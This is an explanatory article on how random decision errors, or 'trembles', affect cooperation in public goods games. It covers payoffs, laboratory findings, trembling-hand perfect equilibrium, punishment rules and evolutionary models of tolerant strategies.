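# Random Decision Errors and Cooperation in Public Goods Games

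## The public goods game and what counts as a decision error

In a public goods game, several people decide, privately and at the same time, how much of a sum of money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Each player earns most by keeping everything, but the group earns most when everyone gives everything. Researchers have run such games since the 1970s to study goods that depend on voluntary payment, such as clean water systems or road repairs. Theorists also use the game. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) uses it as a "null model" of human cooperation and then adds punishment, reward and tolerance.

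Players in these games make mistakes. Someone who means to give 20 tokens may type 2. Game theorists call such slips a "trembling hand", an idea from the German economist Reinhard Selten. The worry is that a few slips could make cooperation break down in a group that plays round after round. In *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games*, Pereda (2024) modelled players who copy the spread of contributions in their group. Pereda suggested adding a trembling hand to the model to learn which level of noise destroys cooperation, but did not run those simulations.

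### The payoffs

Each of N players starts a round with an endowment e and chooses a contribution c between zero and e. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor r and pays every player an equal share. Player i therefore earns

payoff of i = e − c_i + m × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N), where m = r/N.

Economists call m the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each contributed token returns to the person who gave it. The dilemma exists only when m lies between 1/N and 1. If m is above 1, a token given earns its owner more than a token kept, so self-interest already favours giving. If m is below 1/N, the whole group gets back less than one token for each token given, so it is better off if nobody contributes.

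A common laboratory version has four players, 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, so m = 0.4. If nobody gives, everyone ends the round with 20. If everyone gives everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player gives nothing while the other three give 20, the fund holds 60 and each player receives 24. The free rider, who also kept 20, earns 44, and the other three earn 24. These figures come from *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which reports an experiment with 182 young men that added a punishment stage to the game. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 on balance for each token given, and each of the other players gains 0.4. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best reply to every possible choice by the others.

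Group size does not change that conclusion, though it changes how much the group loses by not cooperating. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* used m = 0.3 in groups of 10 and of 100. In both, a player earns 0.7 tokens more by keeping a token than by giving it, yet in the larger group every player would earn 600 tokens a round if everyone gave everything, compared with 20 if everyone gave nothing. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* points out that evolutionary models usually drop the endowment and let a player either pay a fixed cost or pay nothing. An error in such a model can only switch a player between these two choices, whereas a laboratory player with 20 tokens can also give slightly more or less than intended.

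The payoffs also determine how much an error changes each player's earnings. A free rider who gives 20 by accident loses 12 tokens and gives each of the others 8. A full contributor who gives nothing by accident gains 12, and each of the others loses 8. The second error gives the player the same payoff as deliberate free riding, and the rest of the group cannot tell the two apart. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, contrasts public goods games, where "A misstep by one is felt by all," with laboratory markets, where another trader takes advantage of one seller's mistake and the market as a whole stays close to efficient.

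### How people usually play

The dominant strategy poorly describes what people do. In Ledyard's summary, players in a single round typically give between 40 and 60 percent of what would be best for the group. When the game is repeated, contributions usually fall, though rarely to zero. The table gives average contributions as a share of the endowment in two experiments of ten rounds each.

| Experiment | m | Round 1 | Round 10 |
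| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984), groups of 4 and 10 | 0.3 | 43% | 17% |
| Same experiment | 0.75 | 60% | 57% |
| Four players, US university laboratories | 0.4 | 55% | 23% |
| Four players, online | 0.4 | 75% | 39% |

The first two rows, reported by Ledyard, show that the decline is steep when giving costs a lot and almost absent when it costs little. The last two rows come from *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017), which ran the 20-token game described above with 18 groups in the laboratory and 62 online. Laboratory players gave 11.04 tokens at the start and 4.63 at the end. Online players gave more throughout, from 15.00 down to 7.85, but their giving declined at a similar rate.

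Arechar and colleagues also found that for each extra token the other members gave on average in one round, a player gave about one more token in the next (0.95 in the laboratory, 1.04 online). People who respond this way are called conditional cooperators. If most of a group are conditional cooperators, one player's accidentally low contribution gives the others a reason to give less in the next round.

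In the plain public goods game, players usually start by giving about half their endowment and then give less over time, but the game's design can change this pattern considerably. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) sampled 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. It varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat, and whether the tokens began in the players' own accounts or in the fund. In games without punishment, players gave 73 percent of their endowment on average. Outside the laboratory, cooperation does not always fall steadily either. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Members were jointly liable for a loan, so they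 had to meet a repayment threshold, whereas contributions in the laboratory game earn a constant return. The share of each instalment that groups paid on time fell month by month, rose by about four percentage points when a new loan began, and then fell faster than before. Researchers disagree about the cause of such declines. One possible explanation is that players start out confused and gradually learn, which would make some of their early contributions errors.

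### Five things called noise

Writers on cooperation use "noise" for at least five different things, and a result about one need not hold for the others. For example, a player in the four-person game might give nothing for six rounds, then appear to the other players to contribute 8 tokens in the seventh, which would cost 4.8 tokens at m = 0.4. There are several possible explanations.

A positive contribution may be a tremble, meaning that the player intended to contribute zero but slipped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a tremble as a mismatch between a decision and the resulting act that occurs with some small probability. Selten (1974), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, used trembles to refine the definition of equilibrium by asking which equilibria survive when slips are possible but vanishingly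 rare. In a repeated game, trembles also matter in practice. The tremble rate, ε, is the probability that any given choice is a tremble, and the tremble distribution gives the probability of each contribution when a tremble occurs. If all 21 amounts from 0 to 20 are equally likely, the average mistaken contribution is 10 tokens. If slips happen because people forget to enter a number and the software records a zero, every mistaken contribution is zero, and slips harm cooperation much more at the same ε.

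The effects of a tremble can last beyond the round in which it happens. Suppose that four players all give 20, and that each then gives exactly what the other three gave on average in the round before. One of them slips to zero. In the next round that player gives 20 again and the other three give 13.3, for a total of 60 tokens instead of 80. The total stays at 60 in every later round, a quarter below where it started, and the players settle at 15 each. Real players do not match so exactly, but Arechar and colleagues found coefficients near one, so the example is not far-fetched.

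In logit choice, the player chooses each contribution with some probability, which falls as the contribution becomes more costly to the player, and there is no intended contribution from which errors depart. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(λ × payoff from c), where λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 all amounts are equally likely; as λ grows, the player almost always picks the one with the highest payoff. In the 1990s, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this kind of noisy choice, in which players also allow for one another's errors. When λ is positive, the free rider in the example is less likely to give 8 tokens than 2, which costs only 1.2 tokens, whereas a uniform tremble makes the two gifts equally likely.

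A purely selfish logit player with λ = 0.1 (payoffs in tokens) gives 7.9 tokens on average when m = 0.4 and 9.1 when m = 0.75, because each token given reduces the player's own payoff by less in the second case. Real players also give more when m is higher, so that pattern alone does not prove generosity. But a selfish logit player is always more likely to make a smaller gift than a larger one, and so can never average more than 10 tokens out of 20. Neither can a free rider who trembles uniformly. Online players opened with 15 tokens, so something other than these errors must explain their gifts, whether kindness, strategy or misunderstanding.

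In an observation error, a player gives the intended amount but the others receive a wrong report, as when our free rider gave zero and the screen showed 8. Payoffs in that round are unaffected, since the fund pays out on what players really gave. Unlike a tremble, which also changes the fund, an observation error changes only the players' reactions. A conditional cooperator who believes the screen will react as if the free rider had really given 8.

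Confusion means contributing because one misunderstands the payoffs. A player might wrongly believe that the 8 tokens will come back with a profit. Unlike a tremble, this error is systematic, because the player will repeat it in the same direction each round until the mistaken belief goes away. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) formally models a similar error, in which players act on a perceived cost and benefit of the public good, either of which can differ from the real one. Contributing can be an equilibrium among these players if each sees a net personal benefit in it. Experimenters try to screen out confusion beforehand. Arechar and colleagues made participants answer comprehension questions before playing, though such questions can't prevent trembles.

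The last case is random exploration of strategies. A player may give 8 on purpose to see whether the others follow, and game theorists who study learning treat this as a rational way to find out how others play. Many computer models also explore as they learn. Tamura and Morita (2024), in *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, let players learn by Q-learning, in which a program estimates from experience what each action is worth. These programs usually try an action at random now and then, since they cannot learn the value of something they never do. In evolutionary models, an individual explores by replacing its whole rule of behaviour rather than a single action, and may keep the new rule for many rounds.

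These five are hard to tell apart from contributions alone. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey describe individuals who alternate between extreme generosity and extreme selfishness, a pattern that trembles, exploration or a change of mood could all produce. Ledyard notes that experimenters had also seen "pulsing", a contribution larger than the player's previous one, and had guessed that it was an attempt to get others to cooperate, but nobody had isolated it to find out. An experimenter who wants to know what trembles do can therefore either estimate their rate with a statistical model that assumes a form for them, or deliberately add them to the game at a known rate.

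### What it would mean to destroy cooperation

Pereda asked how different levels of trembling would affect the average contribution, the distribution of contributions and conformity in the group. "Destroying cooperation" means something different for each of these three outcomes.

The average contribution, the most familiar measure, cannot reach zero if players tremble. Committed free riders with ε = 0.1 and uniform trembles still give 1 token each on average, because one choice in ten is a slip and the average slip is 10 tokens. The benchmark for a complete collapse of cooperation in the 20-token game should therefore be 10ε, and a low average above that may still include some deliberate giving.

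The contribution distribution is the share of players choosing each possible amount in a round, and an average can hide it completely. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 villagers in Honduras play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, and the two rarely converged afterwards. The average over all players falls between the paths and describes neither well. If trembles pushed some groups from the high path to the low one and left the others alone, the average would decline mildly even though cooperation would be gone in the groups that fell.

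Conformity means moving one's contribution toward what others gave. A simple measure of the result is F, the chance that two different members, picked at random, gave the same amount. Suppose everyone in one group of four gives 10 tokens, while the players in another give 4, 8, 12 and 16. Both groups average 10 tokens, each player receives 16 from the fund, and each group earns 104 tokens in total, but F is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. Everyone in the first group earns 26, while earnings in the second range from 32 for the smallest contributor to 20 for the largest, which gives the larger contributors a reason to cut back.

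F counts only exact matches, so it misses how far apart the other contributions are. A group that gives 0, 0, 20 and 20 has F = 1/3, and so does a group that gives 9, 9, 11 and 11, though the first is sharply divided and the second nearly agrees. F should be accompanied by the distribution of contributions.

Trembles also affect the average and F differently, even before anyone reacts to them. Suppose every member of a group intends the same contribution, with ε = 0.1 and uniform trembles. If they all intend 20, the average drops to 19. If they all intend 10, it stays at 10, and if they all intend 0, it rises to 1. In all three cases, the expected F falls from 1 to about 0.82. The trembles alone cause this drop, so a group would show it even if its members wanted to conform just as much as before.

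## What equilibrium theory says about small errors

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. Game theorists use it to work out what people would do if they all understood the game and expected the others to understand it too. Selten used hypothetical mistakes to rule out implausible equilibria. Actual mistakes matter because in a repeated game they set off punishments, and players who expect those punishments may decide that cooperating is no longer worth it.

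### Testing an equilibrium with imaginary slips

Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002), a survey of the field, gives a simple example. The first player can end the game, taking 1 and leaving 3 for the second player, or can pass the move. If the first player passes, the second player chooses between a split of 3 for the first player and 1 for the second, and nothing for either. Suppose the second player threatens to choose nothing for both, and the first player therefore ends the game. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a second player who actually had to move would take 1 over 0, and the threat doesn't reduce the second player's payoff only because the first player never passes.

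Selten's remedy was to give every move some chance of happening. The procedure starts from the original game and adds slips to it. Every decision has a small tremble rate ε, and the tremble distribution gives every available action some chance of occurring. If s(c) is the probability with which the player means to choose action c, and σ(c) is the probability of c when a slip occurs, then

actual probability of c = (1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c).

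Slips are independent of one another and of what the player meant to do. They create a perturbed game, in which players choose the intentions that serve them best, knowing that everyone may slip. The analyst finds an equilibrium of this game for each of a series of ε values that approach zero. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if at least one such series of equilibria converges to it. In van Damme's example, the first player now sometimes passes by accident, so the second player faces the choice and intends to take the 1 rather than carry out the threat.

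Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember their own past moves has at least one perfect equilibrium. He had already used "perfect" for a weaker concept, now called subgame perfection, and admitted that doing so had been premature.

Because ε goes to zero, trembling-hand perfection tests equilibria of a game without errors and does not predict how a group will behave when its members make mistakes 5 percent of the time. The test is also lenient, because an equilibrium can pass on the strength of one unusual pattern of mistakes even if most other patterns would rule it out.

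Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, thought perfect equilibrium allowed some odd patterns of mistakes. He defined a stricter version, proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are much rarer because people take more care to avoid them. If one action has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times as large, where ε is small. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrikx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, objected that the definition assumes this pattern without giving a reason, and tried to derive it from the players' own strategic choices.

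### The game with a known end

None of this changes the prediction for a public goods game played once. Giving nothing is the best reply to whatever the others do, deliberately or by accident, so each player intends to give nothing at any tremble rate. Slips can only raise observed contributions, as with the free riders who give 1 token out of 20 on average when ε = 10 percent.

Laboratory players give much more than small errors would predict. Arechar and colleagues' players gave an average of 4.63 tokens in the last round. If they were all free riders who gave only by mistake, they would have to tremble 46 percent of the time. Myerson's version of the theory predicts even smaller gifts. Each additional token costs the player more, so a gift is at most ε times as likely as a gift one token smaller. With the same 10 percent chance of a tremble, the average gift is at most about 0.11 tokens.

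Trembles do matter in games where cooperation is an equilibrium, and they can matter a great deal. In *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025), online participants in groups of seven chose ten times between two options. In the basic version, the safe option always paid £1, while the cooperative option paid £1 if at least four of the seven chose it and nothing otherwise. Everyone cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to the safe option still gets £1. But this equilibrium isn't trembling-hand perfect. If there is even a tiny chance that too many others will slip, cooperating pays £1 with a probability just under one, while the safe option pays £1 for certain.

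Participants nevertheless cooperated in 70 percent of their choices in this version, and in 62 percent across all three versions tested. At ε = 5 percent, cooperating is the worse choice only if four or more of the other six players err in the same round, which happens about once in 12,000 rounds. The expected loss from cooperating is therefore less than a hundredth of a penny per round. A loss of any size disqualifies an equilibrium under Selten's test, but real people seem to overlook one this small, particularly if they care about the other players' earnings, which is how Konovalov and colleagues explain the cooperation.

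Equilibrium theory still predicts zero contributions when the public goods game is repeated a known number of times. Giving nothing is dominant in the last round whatever happened earlier, so players have no reason to give in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selten's slips don't change this prediction, because each is a momentary lapse. If a player gives 20 tokens by accident in round three, everyone still expects that player to be perfectly rational in round four.

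Van Damme recounts a long dispute over whether a player should still expect rational play from an opponent who has just made an irrational move. A small, lasting doubt about an opponent's preferences can have a much larger effect than a small chance of a slip. In models of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, a tiny probability that the owner really prefers to fight is enough to make the owner fight, and to keep competitors out, while many rounds remain.

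### Contributing until anyone fails to

When players don't know which round will be the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and the tremble rate becomes important. Selten defined perfection for finite games, but here one can fix the tremble rate ε and check whether any player gains by deviating.

Suppose that each of N players contributes either the whole endowment, counted as 1, or nothing. Everyone sees what each player actually contributed. After each round the game continues with probability δ. An intended contribution turns into nothing with probability ε, independently for each player, while an intended zero stays zero. All players follow a grim trigger, which means they contribute until anyone gives nothing, even by accident, and from then on give nothing.

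Let V be the total a player expects to gain, from now on, over a player in a group where nobody gives. In a cooperative round, the player's own contribution goes through with probability 1 − ε and costs 1 − m. Each of the other N − 1 players' contributions goes through with the same probability and brings in m. The sum is (1 − ε)(mN − 1). Cooperation carries on only if the game continues and all N players avoided a slip, so

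V = (1 − ε)(mN − 1) + δ(1 − ε)^N × V.

A player who deliberately gives nothing collects (1 − ε) × m(N − 1) from the others once, and gains nothing after that. Contributing is the better plan if V is at least that large. Solving the equation for V and rearranging gives

δ(1 − ε)^N ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The left side is the probability that there is a next round and that the group is still cooperating when it begins. The right side is the cost of a player's own contribution divided by the player's return from everyone else's contributions. After cooperation breaks down, no player gains by deviating from the rule, because giving nothing is the best reply when others give nothing.

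The table applies the condition with δ = 0.9, which makes the game last ten rounds on average. The last two columns describe a group whose tremble rate is at the limit.

| Group | Right-hand side | Largest ε | Chance of an error-free round | Average round of the first slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 4, m = 0.4 | 0.50 | 13.7% | 56% | 2.3 |
| N = 100, m = 0.4 | 0.015 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.0 |
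| N = 100, m = 0.016 | 0.62 | 0.37% | 69% | 3.2 |

The two groups of 100 differ only in what a contribution is worth. With m = 0.4, each token contributed produces 40 for the group, so players will keep cooperating even when cooperation is very unlikely to last. With m = 0.016, the multiplier r is 1.6, the same as in the four-player game, but the limit on ε is 37 times lower than for four players. Even the four-player limit is less generous than it looks, because cooperation at that error rate lasts only two or three rounds.

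### An equilibrium that doesn't last

The condition determines whether a rational player would start out contributing, but not how long the group keeps contributing. The chance that nobody makes an error in a given round is (1 − ε)^N, so the first error comes on average in round 1/(1 − (1 − ε)^N), provided the game lasts that long. With four players and ε = 5 percent, 81 percent of rounds are error-free and the first error comes on average in round 5.4. With 100 players and ε = 1 percent, only 37 percent of rounds are error-free and the first error comes on average in round 1.6. The trigger rule is still an equilibrium in both cases at m = 0.4.

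More patience doesn't solve this. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the four-player group can tolerate a tremble rate of up to 15.7 percent, and the game lasts 100 rounds on average. But at ε = 5 percent, the group still cooperates for only about 5 of those rounds.

Pereda asked which level of noise destroys cooperation. Under this rule, the equilibrium disappears at an error rate of 13.7 percent, but most contributions are lost well before that. With four players and δ = 0.9, expected contributions over the whole game, as a share of all endowments, fall from 100 percent without errors to 73 percent at ε = 1 percent, 36 percent at 5 percent and 22 percent at 10 percent. Contributions therefore fall more when the error rate rises from 0 to 1 percent than when it rises from 5 to 10 percent.

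The first slip barely affects conformity. Everyone gives everything before it and nothing afterwards, so F, the chance that two randomly picked members gave the same amount, is 1 in both phases. F drops to one half only in the round when one of the four players slips. A researcher who measured only conformity would therefore see little sign that cooperation had ended.

### Shorter punishments

The obvious repair is to stop punishing after a while. Suppose that after any failure everyone gives nothing for T rounds and then starts contributing again. The same steps as before lead to

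δ(1 − ε)^N × (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ^(T+1)) ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The added fraction is below 1 and approaches 1 as T grows, so a shorter punishment always leaves less room for error, but the group loses less each time someone makes an error. The next table shows both effects for four players with m = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. The last column shows how many more tokens each player can expect to earn than in a group that never cooperates, when endowments are 20 tokens and ε = 5 percent.

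| Rounds of punishment | Largest ε | Gain at ε = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | never an equilibrium | – |
| 2 | 5.7% | 87 |
| 3 | 8.4% | 78 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 68 |
| Forever | 13.7% | 43 |

If players kept contributing after every slip and punished no one, each would gain 114 tokens, but nobody would have a reason to contribute. Two rounds of punishment preserve about three quarters of that gain, and permanent punishment preserves little more than a third. One round is too weak to deter free riding even when nobody slips. Groups that slip 5 percent of the time therefore do best with two rounds, the shortest punishment that still deters free riding, but two rounds are no longer enough if they slip 6 percent of the time.

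A group can also keep the permanent punishment but use it less often. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, describe a lottery that does this for a seller who sometimes delivers poor quality by mistake. After a bad outcome, the buyers abandon the seller only with some probability. In the four-player public goods game at ε = 5 percent, ending cooperation with a probability of about 18 percent after each imperfect round is just enough to deter free riding, and it gives each player 88 tokens. This requires a random device that all players can see and trust.

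Both repairs cause some loss because players punish slips, and the loss remains however patient the players are. Players cannot tell a slip from free riding, so they cannot stop punishing slips without also letting free riders go unpunished.

Players can, however, react to the number of failures. If cooperation ends only when two or more of the four players fail in the same round, the gain at ε = 5 percent rises to 101 tokens. This rule is an equilibrium at 5 percent but not at 2 percent, because when errors are rare, a free rider can count on being the only one to fail that round, so cooperation continues. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) studies similar tolerant rules in populations whose members revise their strategies.

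### Why large groups need to know who failed

The trigger rule only requires players to learn whether everyone contributed, a single yes or no. Sugaya and Wolitzky begin with this case. Without trembles, one such signal per round can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player's choice determines the signal. With trembles, someone else in a large group almost certainly fails to contribute, so one more failure doesn't change the signal, and no player has a reason to contribute.

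If r stays at 1.6 and δ at 0.9, a group of 100 can tolerate a total of 0.37 slips per round, and so can a group of 1,000. The limit on each member's tremble rate therefore falls from 0.37 percent in the smaller group to 0.037 percent in the larger one.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the difficulty is general when each player's payoffs stay within fixed bounds as the group grows, as they do when r is constant. For a given δ, the information the group needs about its members' actions, measured in bits, grows in proportion to N. If the whole group always shares the punishment, cooperation remains possible only if the expected length of the game grows exponentially with N, even when everyone sees every action perfectly.

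*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) describes a related collapse when the noise is in what players learn about one another's actions. Folk theorems show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome in a repeated game, but with this noise these theorems often fail in large groups.

The solution is to punish only the player who failed to cooperate. If the group observes each member's action with a fixed probability and punishes only the member responsible, the patience that cooperation requires grows with just the logarithm of the group's size. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 members. It checks each producer's sales and can fine offenders or impound their syrup, so it doesn't need to threaten a general price war.

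A public goods group without fines could do something similar by having the member who failed continue contributing while the others keep their tokens. In the four-player game, one round of this costs that member 12 tokens and earns each of the others 8. This works only if the group knows who failed. If players see only the total in the fund, they can punish only by giving less themselves, which hurts everyone.

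Targeting works against slips because a member who slipped today will probably contribute tomorrow, but it does not work against people who never contribute. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that if some players may never contribute, large populations cannot provide a public good voluntarily, even when the group can direct money rewards to particular members. A few committed free riders are therefore a worse problem for large groups than a population of cooperators who sometimes make mistakes.

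Another possibility is to make the groups smaller. *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) models organisations as repeated dilemmas with many players. Conditional cooperation works well in the model when members can perfectly monitor how individual choices affect the group's payoff, but it loses value rapidly when they cannot. The best arrangement is often a hierarchy, with reciprocity inside small units and a central authority providing individual incentives. Under the trigger condition with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, 100 people in a single group can sustain the rule only if each slips less than once in 270 rounds. If they split into 25 groups of four, each with its own fund, each person can slip about once in seven rounds.

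## Strategies for repeated play when players make mistakes

Evolutionary models replace the rational players of equilibrium theory with a large population whose members each follow some rule, meet in groups to play, and occasionally copy a rule that earns more than their own. A rule is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. If some alternative does exactly as well, the established rule is only neutrally stable, and that alternative can become common by chance.

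Theorists who add errors to these models have found that errors set off retaliation, so cooperation ends sooner. They have also found, in apparent conflict with this, that errors can make cooperative rules evolutionarily stable when those rules would otherwise give way to free riding.

### How one slip ends cooperation

The simplest case has two players who each either cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. Suppose two such players, Ann and Ben, are cooperating and Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another error. That error may restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting, and over a very long game they cooperate in only half of their moves. Rarer errors don't raise this share, because they lengthen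 periods of cooperation and periods with defection alike.

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the payoffs for pairs of players who take turns moving and sometimes make mistakes. Two unconditional cooperators earn 190 each over a game, two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5 each, and two unconditional defectors earn 10 each. Two players who retaliate once and then cooperate again earn 174.8 each.

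Groups have the same trouble: under the trigger rule, four players who slip 5 percent of the time cooperate for only about five rounds.

### How errors keep free riders out

The argument that errors support cooperation comes from *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Jun Sok Huhh. They use the all-or-nothing game from the trigger-rule calculation, except that players learn only how many gave, not who. A player using the rule T_k gives in the first round and keeps giving as long as at least k of the other N − 1 members gave in the previous round. In a group of four, T_3 players stop if even one other member fails to give, T_2 players tolerate one such failure and T_1 players tolerate two. T_0 players always give and T_4 players never do.

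Suppose first that nobody makes errors, m = 0.4, δ = 0.9, and the whole population uses T_3. Each player expects to earn 120 tokens more over the game than in a group where nobody gives. A free rider earns only 24 tokens more, all in the first round, so free riders die out.

A T_2 player who joins this population also gives in every round and gains 120 tokens. The two rules produce the same behaviour because there are no failures to tolerate, so the share of T_2 players can rise by chance, a process biologists call drift. Once T_2 players are common, a free rider grouped with three of them gains 24 tokens in every round, or 240 over the game, while each of the three gains only 40. Free riders then spread and cooperation collapses. The strict rule is neutrally stable, and the tolerant rules aren't stable at all.

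If players slip at rate ε, the slips again only turn gifts into zeros. Choi and Huhh justify this by noting that giving takes an action and keeping the money doesn't. When someone in a T_3 group slips, the T_3 players stop giving, but a T_2 player among them gives once more, alone, and loses 12 tokens. Tolerant players in a strict population now earn less than strict ones, so they can no longer accumulate there as they could without slips.

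Errors protect the tolerant rules in a different way. T_2, the rule from the previous section, ends cooperation only after two failures in one round. A free rider causes one failure every round, so a single error by any of the other three players ends cooperation. With ε = 5 percent, the chance of such an error is 14 percent per round, whereas four T_2 players have only a 1.4 percent chance per round of losing cooperation. The free rider ends with 100 tokens, against 101 for a T_2 player in a group without free riders. At ε = 2 percent, free riding is more profitable, with 154 tokens for the free rider against 115 for the T_2 player.

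### Which rule an error rate supports

A rule that tolerates s failures, where s = N − k − 1, resists free riders if

δ(1 − ε) × P(exactly s of the others slip) / [1 − δ × P(fewer than s of the others slip)] > (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The numerator is the probability that the game continues and the player's own contribution decides whether cooperation continues. The denominator accounts for rounds in which the group would keep cooperating whatever the player did. For the strict rule, s is 0 and the condition matches the one for the trigger rule in the previous section. Choi and Huhh prove that a rule that meets this condition also resists stricter conditional rules, and that more tolerant newcomers always earn less. The table applies the condition to the four-player game with m = 0.4.

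| Rule | Failures tolerated | Stable error rates, δ = 0.9 | Stable error rates, δ = 0.99 | Share of endowments given if all use it, ε = 5%, δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T_3 | 0 | above 0, below 13.7% | above 0, below 15.7% | 36% |
| T_2 | 1 | 4.8% to 21.2% | 0.3% to 27.5% | 84% |
| T_1 | 2 | none | 6.5% to 37.9% | 95% |

Both ends of the range of error rates move up as players become more tolerant, and Choi and Huhh prove this for groups of any size when repetition is likely enough. The lower end falls toward zero as δ approaches 1. The error rate therefore narrows down the many cooperative equilibria of a repeated game, because strict rules are ruled out when errors are frequent and tolerant rules when errors are rare.

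Oddly, this means that more errors can go with more giving if the population changes its rule, which matters for Pereda's question about the level of noise that destroys cooperation. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 2 percent, only the strict rule is stable, and the group gives 58 percent of its endowments over the game. With the same δ and ε = 5 percent, the group could use T_2 and give 84 percent.

Universal free riding is also stable in the model, so the population may never change. A lone conditional cooperator contributes once, gets nothing from the others and loses 12 tokens. Choi and Huhh set aside the question of how cooperation starts, although earlier work had found that starting it is hard in large groups. Their players also never forgive once cooperation has broken down, so the model leaves out any way a group might recover.

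The protection against drift is weak when errors are very rare. At one slip per thousand choices, a tolerant player in a strict population loses less than half a token out of about 116, and luck can easily outweigh that loss in a small population. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated two-player games in which every choice had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of going the other way. Populations still typically lost cooperation by drifting toward leniency.

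In Nowak's simulations, a large population with a steady supply of new strategies slowed the drift. With 1,000 players and a new random strategy in 0.5 to 5 percent of updates, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating. In populations of 100, more new strategies shortened the cooperative periods. New strategies probably have some of the same effect as errors in Choi and Huhh, because a mixed population includes players who defect, which makes lenient and strict players earn different amounts.

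### The two-player versions

The argument was first made for two-player games. Choi (2007), in *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that errors make some conditional cooperators stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation, relative to its cost, is neither too low nor too high. If the benefit is too low, cooperation isn't worth protecting. The upper limit probably arises because forgiving a mistake can restore cooperation. If the benefit is high enough, forgiving players earn more than strict ones and spread until free riders can exploit them.

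The upper limit disappears in the group model. A higher m always makes the condition easier to meet, because retaliation is permanent and one player's forgiveness cannot restore cooperation. The limit might well return in a group where forgiveness could restore cooperation.

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, describe the same contrast between play with and without errors for two players who remember only the last round. Without errors, no such cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable. If the players move at the same time, one becomes stable when rare errors occur and the benefit of cooperation is large enough. If they take turns, every cooperative equilibrium requires players to choose at random in some situations, and none is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation still evolved in the alternating game, but it tended to be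 less common and shorter-lived than in the simultaneous game.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, let players transfer variable amounts, which is closer to a game with 20 tokens. Players' actual transfers were scattered around the intended ones, so mistakes were common but varied in size. For strategies with three or four adjustable parts, adding mistakes hardly changed the results. For strategies with two, mistakes greatly slowed the spread of cooperation when only repetition supported it. So even if errors help sustain cooperation, they can make it harder to establish.

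### Repairing cooperation after a mistake

Players can also follow a rule that brings everyone back to cooperation after a slip, instead of tolerating it. The best-known such rule for two players is win-stay lose-shift, in which players repeat a move that earned a high payoff and change one that earned a low payoff. Suppose Ann slips and defects against Ben. Ann did well, so she defects again, while Ben did badly, so he switches to defecting. Now both do badly, so both switch and cooperate in the third round. Park and colleagues describe this strategy as stable when players move simultaneously.

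Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, considered every rule that depends only on how many members gave in the last round, which makes 128 rules for a group of five. Populations spent much of their time near one rule, which tells a player to give only after a round in which everybody gave or nobody did. After a slip, nobody gives for one round, and then everybody gives again. In groups of five, players kept giving after unanimous rounds at error rates up to about 20 percent. Above 10 percent, evolution also favoured players who gave even after a few members had not.

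All-or-None players also resist drift. If a population of them contains a few unconditional givers, the All-or-None players keep their tokens after a mistake while the unconditional givers continue to give. The unconditional givers therefore earn less and can't become common by luck.

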